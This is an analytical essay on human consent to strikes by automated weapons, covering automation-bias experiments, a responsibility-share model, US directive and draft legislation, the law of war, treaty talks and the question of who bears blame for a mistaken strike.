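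In the largest experiment on the question, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were their own side's or the enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture. After answering, they received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

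Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in the practice round | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer, overall | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed it after advice from an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
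| Changed it after advice from a human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed it when told the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed it when told the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

In the paper's summary statistics, the overall rates are 23% and 14%, roughly double, but the gap between the groups is similar. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to both errors, and suggest that military education and training with AI may be the reason.

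A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be how well each group could do the task (first row of the table). During practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, the public got 52% right, when guessing would have given 50%. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, and the cadets, who could do the task, needed it less. The cadets did respond to the description of the adviser, which the public hardly noticed, but the description did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the experimenters also varied that at random. The operator of a real weapon would need to know how reliable the system is in the conditions she faces.

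Another recent experiment, reported in "Black Box Warfare", instead found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. According to the paper's abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

In both studies, soldiers did not approve everything a computer proposed. Whether the adviser was a human or a computer mattered in one study, but the cadets in the other treated human and AI advice almost alike. People may be less willing to accept a machine's advice on a strike that may kill bystanders, which is partly a moral decision, than on identifying an aircraft from its wings, which is a perceptual task with a right answer.

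Neither experiment reproduces a long shift in a war. Press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searched for suspected militants in Gaza, described operators approving its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these early reports were probably wrong about the speed of decisions, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the important consent was given earlier, by whoever decided what level of confidence was sufficient.

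A refusal also isn't evidence of understanding. An operator who rejects half of all proposals because she dislikes computers will stop some wrongful strikes and many justified ones without examining any of them. A reviewer who sees only approval rates cannot distinguish her from an operator who studies each case.

### How much of the outcome depends on the person

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much a person contributes to a system's decisions. Let Y be the machine's output ("target" or "not a target") and Z what the whole system does (fire or hold). The person's share is

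Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the system will fire on the next vehicle. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. In this model the machine's output is fixed by then, so whatever uncertainty remains must come from the person.

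Suppose the patrol aircraft's software labels 20 of every 100 vehicles as launchers, and the operator never attacks the others. If she refuses one proposal in 100, the remaining uncertainty is 0.2 × h(0.01), or about 0.016. The system fires on 19.8% of all vehicles, so H(Z) is h(0.198), or about 0.718. Her share is 0.016/0.718, or about 2%.

| Operator | Uncertainty about firing | Left once the output is known | Her share |
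| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves every proposal | 0.722 | 0 | 0% |
| Refuses 1 in 100 | 0.718 | 0.016 | 2% |
| Refuses 1 in 10 | 0.680 | 0.094 | 14% |
| Refuses half | 0.469 | 0.200 | 43% |

If an operator approves everything the software proposes, her share in the decision is zero, even though the aircraft cannot fire without her. Every shot could be predicted from the software's output alone.

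The share measures how much the outcome varies with the operator. It can show that she makes no difference, but not whether a difference she makes is good. An operator who tosses a coin over each proposal gets 43%. One who studies every image and refuses only the single water tanker in 100 proposals gets 2%, even though she has done what the consent gate is for. If the software made no mistakes that day, an equally careful operator would get zero.

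Douer and Meyer also calculated what share a perfectly rational operator would have. They assumed that she and the machine each observe a different property of the object, such as its appearance and its radar signature, and that she knows how good the machine is. Her share depends most on the sensitivity of each, meaning how well they can tell targets from other things.

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
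| --- | --- |
| Less than a third | Nearly all |
| Equal, both poor | 60–80% |
| Equal, both good | 40–60% |
| More than double | Under 20% |
| More than triple | Close to zero |

These figures imply that a low share need not come from laziness. An operator who knows that the machine sees three times as well as she does should usually defer to it. Douer and Meyer therefore call the demand to keep a human in the loop potentially misleading, because as technology improves, the person will have the same duty but less and less effect.

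The operator's share rises again if she and the designers want different things. When the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if her threshold for firing is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. An operator who cares much more than the designers did about not killing a tanker driver will refuse many proposals that the software rates as good. She is worse than the machine at identifying targets, but she contributes a different judgement about how bad a mistake would be.

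The model assigns the same share to an operator whose approval the machine needs and to one who can only object. It does so because it leaves out time, and the two rules differ only when the operator doesn't answer.

### What makes consent better informed

Putting more information on the screen does not reliably help. In the Israeli study, explanations of the AI's recommendation reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. Less aversion is an improvement only if the additional approvals are right. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In their reading of the research, the designs that work best make people engage critically and check the output independently.

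Showing people the consequences of a choice can make them perform worse. In the simulation with four uncrewed aircraft, one version of the display predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. Operators performed worst with this version of the four tested, because they tried to perfect the whole schedule and neglected what was about to happen. A display for approving a strike should probably show only what is within the blast radius, which of the software's outputs are uncertain, and what has changed since the operator last looked. For a flight management computer, the equivalent is a message that it has deleted three altitude limits.

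Requiring a reason makes an operator answerable for her decision. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer automation-bias errors than the other participants. Writing a reason for each approval differs from expecting to justify oneself later, and may work less well. After 50 strikes an operator will have a standard sentence, and the software may offer to fill it in. A request for the strongest evidence against approving the strike would be harder to answer by rote.

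A minimum viewing time is easy to enforce. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including a 30-second wait and having them decide for themselves before seeing the advice. Among 199 participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these methods as a group reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. Waiting cannot help the pilots who read the right page and still missed the error, and it uses up time. The operator who needs 12 seconds to study an image has 7 seconds to spare in a 25-second window, so requiring 20 seconds of viewing would make every answer a second late.

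Deciding first also leaves a useful record of what the operator thought before the machine influenced her. Every participant in the aircraft-identification experiments decided first, so those experiments may understate the automation bias of an operator whose screen shows the proposed target from the start.

The number of requests matters as much as how they are presented. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the targeting system Maven matched, with 20 people, the work of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Each person then has far more targets to examine, unless there are fewer targets overall.

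Suppose requests reach the patrol aircraft's operator at random. Each one takes her 17 seconds, and she can start at most 7 seconds late and still answer within the window. She therefore can't properly answer a request in time if it arrives less than 10 seconds after the previous one. At an average of one request a minute, about 15% arrive that close together, and at two a minute, about 28% do. Limiting the average number per hour does not prevent this, because requests can still bunch together. The system also needs a minimum gap between requests, or a second operator to take the overflow.

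Having a second person check the same request has helped less than researchers hoped. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. This may be because both people look at the same screen, much as the Patriot command centre in 2003 relied on its batteries' reports. A reviewer is more likely to catch the error if they use a different source, such as another aircraft's camera, or identify the object before hearing what the first person decided.

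In the same experiment, training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no less likely to miss what the automation left out. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends formal qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. It also warns that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

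Airport X-ray screeners rarely see a weapon, so the machines sometimes insert a picture of one to keep them alert and measure how many they miss. An armed aircraft could send its operator an occasional false proposal, with the consent signal disconnected from the missile. This would give her a reason to keep checking and give her commander an estimate of how often she approves an attack on the wrong target, such as a water tanker. The tests would also take some of her time, and an operator who suspects that a proposal is only a test may be less careful with a real one.

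## What the law requires, and who answers for a consented act

Neither US policy nor the law of war requires a person to approve each shot before a weapon fires. Both place duties on the people who design, choose and use the weapon, but neither specifies how long before an attack the last human decision may be made. The clearest exception in US policy is for nuclear weapons.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

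The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The primer also quotes a 2018 US white paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ even between functions of the same weapon. A commander who learns the patrol aircraft's limits, picks a stretch of road and launches it may therefore have exercised enough judgement without seeing any target.

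The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can monitor and halt. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

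| Patrol aircraft's rule | Category | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs a yes | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Waits for a no | Operator-supervised autonomous | Required |
| Never asks | Autonomous | Required |

A manufacturer therefore avoids the senior review if it builds in a consent gate and offers no other mode. The directive thus encourages consent to each target without requiring it. A ship's automatic gun also avoids the review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against objects such as missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", and a law passed for 2026 requires the department to tell Congress when that happens.

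In one situation, the directive does require a weapon to end its attack or get further input from its operator. This applies when the weapon cannot complete the attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. The rule would stop the patrol aircraft from following a launcher into a town, but it would not save the captured launcher, because the aircraft could not detect that the commander's intentions had changed.

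The category can also depend more on orders than on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril markets as having an operator "on the loop". The drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. If only standard procedure requires the operator's decision, a commander could remove that requirement with a new order, without modifying the aircraft.

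### The order to update the directive

In early June 2026 the White House issued a national security memorandum on speeding up the military's use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, according to Just Security. That period ended in early September, but no replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the directive's 2023 text is still the best guide to US policy.

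Just Security calls for the update to specify how narrowly an operator must define a target group. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones are allowed to find and attack the tanks individually. If they are, the operator's consent to attack "that formation" extends to any tank in the area that might have belonged to it. If those attacks violate the law of war, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be liable.

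### What Congress has proposed

A directive is internal policy that the department can change, whereas a statute would bind it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft repeats the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Weapons would have to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or stop, and record how they selected targets. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

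Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This ban is weaker than the headline implies because it keeps the flexible word "appropriate".

Much of the wording comes from earlier bills. One of them, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate, defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability to exercise "informed human agency". This includes understanding the weapon's operational context and being able to supervise, intervene in or end its use of force. But four of the bill's provisions are qualified by "when appropriate given system design". The maker of a drone with no radio could argue that its design makes intervention inappropriate, which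 would exempt the kind of weapon for which the rule matters most.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, comes closer to a rule about consent. The version before the U.S. Senate would prohibit a weapon from widening its own targets, area or time "without explicit human authorization". Its definition of "specific target group" excludes a general type, such as one model of tank. The commander's recorded authorisation for the patrol aircraft covered attacks on rocket launchers of one model, so the bill would class the aircraft as autonomous, not semi-autonomous.

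Schiff's clause on lost communications is harder to interpret. It bars an uncrewed weapon that loses its link from selecting and engaging individual targets, groups or types that an authorised operator has not previously selected. At 14:27 the aircraft encounters a launcher that no operator had selected, though the commander had selected its type. A strict reading forbids the attack, but a loose one permits it because she chose the type.

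A third proposal, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill before the U.S. Senate. It would give the decision to a much more senior official, who would have to approve each high-consequence use of AI in writing before deployment, after testing and legal review.

| Text | Human decision required | Consent to each target? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Judgement in design and use, and senior approval of most autonomous weapons | No |
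| Senate committee draft | The same judgement, with means to supervise and stop | No |
| Kelly's bill | Ability to supervise and stop, where the design suits it | No |
| Schiff's bill | A commander's authorisation to go beyond set limits | Only outside those limits |
| Gillibrand's bill | Written approval of each category of use | No |

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on 8 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The June wording on human judgement will bind the department only if the version that becomes law keeps it. Under the June draft, the Pentagon's office for operational testing would check that the weapons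 work as expected, but the Arms Control Association notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

### Nuclear weapons

The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The defence act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

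These are statements of policy, but the Senate committee's draft would have prohibited the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association, the draft left out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

The omission matters because of what the earlier experiments found about people approving a computer's suggestions. A president who chooses from three strike options has decided to launch, but if software wrote the options and estimated how many people each would kill, the president may have little chance to check the options or the estimates. The 2022 promise covers this case better than the draft ban because it extends to actions that inform the decision.

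For most purposes, nuclear policy can strictly require human consent, because launch orders are rare and a state whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait for a human answer. This argument is weaker for a state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders within minutes.

### A contract as a consent rule

Companies that supply AI models can also set conditions on their use. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use the models that way, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. At the end of February the President told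 federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the same time and published part of it. Under the weapons clause, the department may not let the system direct autonomous weapons on its own where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The system also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that require "approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules.

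This clause adds little protection, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control or approval. Directive 3000.09 requires judgement, which the Congressional Research Service explicitly distinguishes from control. OpenAI pointed to two further safeguards. It said that the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract, and that it would supply the models only through the cloud. The second safeguard is stronger, because a drone that has cut its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. However, it does not prevent a model on a server from picking targets and sending them to an operator for quick approval.

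Anthropic's exclusion was clearer, but a private contract is a poor place for such a rule because it binds only one supplier, outsiders can rarely read it, and the customer can buy elsewhere.

### What the law of war asks of the person who decides

International humanitarian law restricts attacks, whoever or whatever carries them out. Its most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not joined, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

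Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precautions, in Article 57, require "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to refrain from a disproportionate attack. They or others must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

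These rules do not mention consent, and an operator's consent cannot make an unlawful strike lawful. Her consent matters because it may be the decision to which these duties apply. If she "decides upon" the attack on the vehicle, she must do everything feasible to verify that it is a launcher. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time. With 12 seconds to study an image, she may be able to do very little. This may excuse her, but it raises the question whether the people who planned the operation could feasibly have given her more time or a second camera.

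Lawyers have long disagreed about how far down the chain of command these duties reach. When Switzerland joined the protocol, it declared that the main precautions bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger unit. It withdrew the reservation in 2005. Under the earlier Swiss view, those precautions would not bind a low-ranking drone operator who approves 50 strikes in a shift, which seems risky for everyone else.

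A commander who consents in advance must meet her legal duties when she signs, and her decision is judged on the information reasonably available to her then. If she knew that only 26% of the software's matches would be launchers by the sixth hour and still signed for six hours, she would struggle to show that she had taken all feasible precautions, even if the only strike hit a launcher in the first hour.

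The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to apply to a weapon without a link. It applies when something "becomes apparent", but the protocol does not specify to whom. If friendly troops capture the launcher, the commander may know this but cannot reach the aircraft, while the aircraft does not detect the change and has no legal duties. One view is that she has complied because cancelling is no longer feasible. Another is that she failed to take precautions when she sent a weapon she could not recall into an area where the facts were likely to change. The second view fits the purpose of the rule better. It still allows some weapons that cannot be recalled, such as shells, but it makes a long flight time much harder to justify.

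Proportionality is the hardest duty to hand to a machine. Software can estimate how many people are within a blast radius, but whether four deaths are excessive for destroying one launcher depends on what the launcher is about to do, and the law gives no formula for weighing deaths against military advantage. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual holds that the rules bind persons and do not require a weapon to make legal determinations. On that view, a commander can decide in advance that the small missile is proportionate if nobody is within 50 metres. This works while the conditions are simple enough to write down and the military advantage stays roughly what she expected.

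### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States conduct these reviews themselves and need not publish them. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

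For an automated weapon, the reviewer should assess the consent rule along with the missile. The patrol aircraft may be lawful on an open road with an operator approving each target, and unlawful near a town under the rule that requires no approval. If the two rules differ only by a menu setting, approving the aircraft means little unless the approval also fixes that setting. The US directive partly addresses this by requiring a new senior review for a large change in algorithms, missions, environments or targets. Shortening the veto window might not count as a large change, even though it could leave the operator only enough time to guess whether to object.

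### The consensus text of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument".

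The group describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari calls this wording a mixed success that leaves key questions unresolved (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

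Sari criticizes the words "combination" and "capable". Earlier drafts used the narrower idea of functionally integrated components, which limited the description to parts the weapon needed to work. That excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said the new wording means the same thing. Sari doubts this because, in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, different sensors may find the target on different days, so nobody could list the parts of the "weapon system" beforehand. And if being capable of contributing is enough, states might have to review ordinary sensors under Article 36.

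The phrase on intervention leaves as much room for dispute. If the patrol aircraft may attack unless someone says no, it can kill without anyone intervening, so it seems to meet the description. A state could reply that a person who watches the screen and chooses to stay silent has intervened. The word "capable" raises another difficulty when only the operating procedure requires consent, because the aircraft is still capable of attacking without a yes, even if no commander would let it.

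### Why there is still no treaty

The convention's Review Conference in November 2026 could have started formal negotiations on these elements, but it failed to agree on a clear negotiating mandate. The United Nations Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and prohibits the use of any autonomous weapon to target people. For other uses, it proposes human supervision and limits on the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. Most of these limits correspond to entries in the commander's consent record. The treaty would in effect require commanders to keep the scope of their consent narrow, without requiring them to approve each shot.

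Human Rights Watch goes further. It wants the law to require meaningful human control over the use of force, and to ban both weapons that operate without it and weapons that target people. Because one objector can stop the Geneva talks, it favours moving negotiations to the UN General Assembly or to a separate process like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. In December 2024, the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three. That majority could easily write a treaty, but the states building the weapons might not join.

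Russia, one of the three, argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. India has called a binding treaty premature. The United States does not support a ban, and in November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution. It prefers non-binding commitments such as its 2023 political declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. In a March 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the United States argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

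That argument is good against a ban on all automation in weapons. It is weaker against limits on area and duration, since a commander cannot predict from a weapon's accuracy on a test range what will be on the road in five hours. The claim that existing law is sufficient has a similar weakness, because the law requires people to take precautions but does not settle how long before the explosion they may take the last one. Supporters of a treaty want a rule on that point, while opponents want to keep the answer flexible.

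### Does a recorded yes make the operator liable?

Suppose the operator approves a strike on a water tanker, and the log records her approval. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for the crime of directing an attack against civilians. If she honestly believed that the tanker was a launcher, she had neither. The log proves that she approved the strike, but a prosecutor would also have to prove her state of mind.

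Some courts do not require full intent. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilfully attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, though not merely negligently. An operator who approves every proposed attack without opening the image might be reckless by this standard, and a consent log showing half-second approvals would then be evidence against her.

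Armies usually treat an honest mistake as a disciplinary matter. In October 2015 a US gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Its crew had meant to attack a different building. The US military disciplined 16 people but found no war crime, because nobody had intended to strike a hospital.

A commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. This doctrine fits badly here because it presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine cannot do and an operator who made an honest mistake has not done. In these cases, the commander's liability has to rest on her own conduct, such as deploying a weapon she knew to be unreliable.

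Manufacturers have strong protection in American courts. Relatives of the people killed on the Iranian airliner that USS Vincennes shot down sued the government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The government is immune from suits over its forces' combat activities, and the court applied the same reasoning to the companies. Even outside combat, a contractor can often escape liability for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of.

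In principle, the state is the most reliable party to hold responsible. Under Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. No one has to prove which individual was at fault. In practice, states often pay without admitting a violation, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on the airliner.

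### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for each death. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender, and asked who would be responsible. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they cannot control a system designed to make its own choices. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target. The machine chose the target, but nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

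His argument depends on the machine making choices that no person controls or can foresee. An operator who consents to each target has chosen to attack that particular vehicle, but her consent closes the gap in responsibility only if she was able to judge the proposal. If she has no time to judge it, or sees only the software's label, the choice is still mostly the machine's.

Ronald Arkin proposed that people explicitly accept responsibility before the mission, and his design includes a responsibility advisor for this purpose. In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens similarly proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

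A signature can settle who must pay, resign or face an inquiry. A guarantor who signs for a friend's loan owes the money if the friend disappears, although the guarantor did nothing wrong. But if a weapon does something nobody could have foreseen, having signed for it does not make the signer any more at fault. Sparrow could fairly object that Arkin has found a person to hold responsible without showing that she deserves it. Still, the promise may change behaviour, because a general who knows that his career depends on the weapon will ask harder questions about the tests.

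The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, despite having had little control, and so protect the technology and its makers. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was looking away from the road. Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for a second after it detected a hazard, and had not built in an alert for the driver. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

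The driver was at fault because her job was to watch the road. But Uber had given a lone person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly. A consent gate can give a weapon's operator the same kind of task, and it also records her name in a log.

### One strike, three people

Suppose a company sells the patrol aircraft's software with a test result showing that it mistakes one ordinary lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. Its engineers know that in blowing dust the software mistakes one water tanker in 40 for a launcher, but the manual omits this. To save staff, the commander assigns two aircraft to one operator. On a dusty afternoon, a request arrives six seconds after another one. The operator needs 17 seconds to deal with a request, and when she finishes the first she has 13 seconds left for the second. She approves the second strike, and the missile kills the driver of a water tanker.

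The log shows a proposed attack and an operator's approval. A board of inquiry that read only the log would blame her, as Elish predicts. She could have let the request lapse, which would have been better. But she believed the information from a well-tested system and used all the time she had, so a criminal conviction is very unlikely. By Douer and Meyer's measure, her share of the decisions may be only about 2%.

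The commander bears more blame, because she chose the workload and could have arranged for a second operator. If she had signed an acceptance of responsibility, as Arkin proposed, the inquiry would have a starting point. But she signed relying on the figure of one in 1,000. The company is the most blameworthy of the three, because it knew that the figure was misleading in dust. It might lose the contractor's defence because it didn't disclose this, but the rule in *Koohi* could still bar the driver's family from suing in an American court.

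People were at fault in this case and an inquiry could identify them, so Sparrow's responsibility gap does not arise. However, the legal consequences did not match the fault. Small changes in the facts would change who was at fault.

| What the inquiry finds | Who is most at fault |
| --- | --- |
| The company hid the result for dust | The company |
| The company disclosed it, and the commander flew in dust anyway | The commander |
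| The image plainly showed a tanker, and the operator had ample time | The operator |
| The enemy had disguised a launcher as a tanker the day before, and everyone took reasonable care | Nobody on the attacking side, though the state could still compensate the family |

Some deaths in war and on the roads are ones for which nobody deserves blame, so the last row is not necessarily a gap in responsibility. Sparrow's argument is strongest where a weapon regularly produces such cases and its users know it. They can then foresee that it will kill the wrong people, even if not which people, and they can answer for choosing to use it.

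An inquiry can tell these cases apart only with the right records. Kelly's and Schiff's bills would both require records of the target data, the decision logic and the operator's actions. In the tanker case, the inquiry would also need the image as the operator saw it, the time she had left and the number of requests waiting, because a consent log without those details mainly protects the people who designed her job.

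### The person who agreed to nothing

All these arrangements concern the attacker's consent, and some critics think they miss the main wrong. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that robots perhaps should not have the power of life and death over people, even if they could comply with the law of war. On this view, a machine that matches a person to a pattern treats the person as an object. It cannot understand what it is taking away, and the victim cannot appeal to it for mercy. An operator's approval at least means that a human decided to kill.

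One reply draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's argument that people who volunteer for military service accept that enemy soldiers may permissibly kill them in war. This argument does not cover conscripts, and certainly not the driver of the water tanker. It is also doubtful that volunteers who accepted the risk of being killed by other soldiers thereby accepted being killed by any means.

Another reply is that killing in war has never depended on the victim's consent. A person who fires rockets at a village may become liable to attack by doing so, just as the victim of a mugging may fight back without the mugger's permission. If that is right, the driver's lack of consent gives him no complaint against a machine that he would not also have against a pilot who mistook him for a rocket crew.

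The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has questioned whether dignity distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons. Firing a shell at a map reference shows the victims no more respect than using a drone does, and a soldier acting from hatred may show them less. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner could have refused to fire. That is true, but the gunner never saw the victims either, so the argument must depend on a person making the decision rather than on that person encountering the victims.

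If so, the objection applies to some weapons that have a consent gate. An operator who approves a label on a screen after two seconds has not seriously considered the person in the vehicle. But a commander who spends a week deciding whether to send an autonomous weapon against a particular headquarters may have thought hard about the people inside. Heyns's concern is a reason to want real deliberation about each killing, which a rule that only requires somebody to press a button does not ensure.
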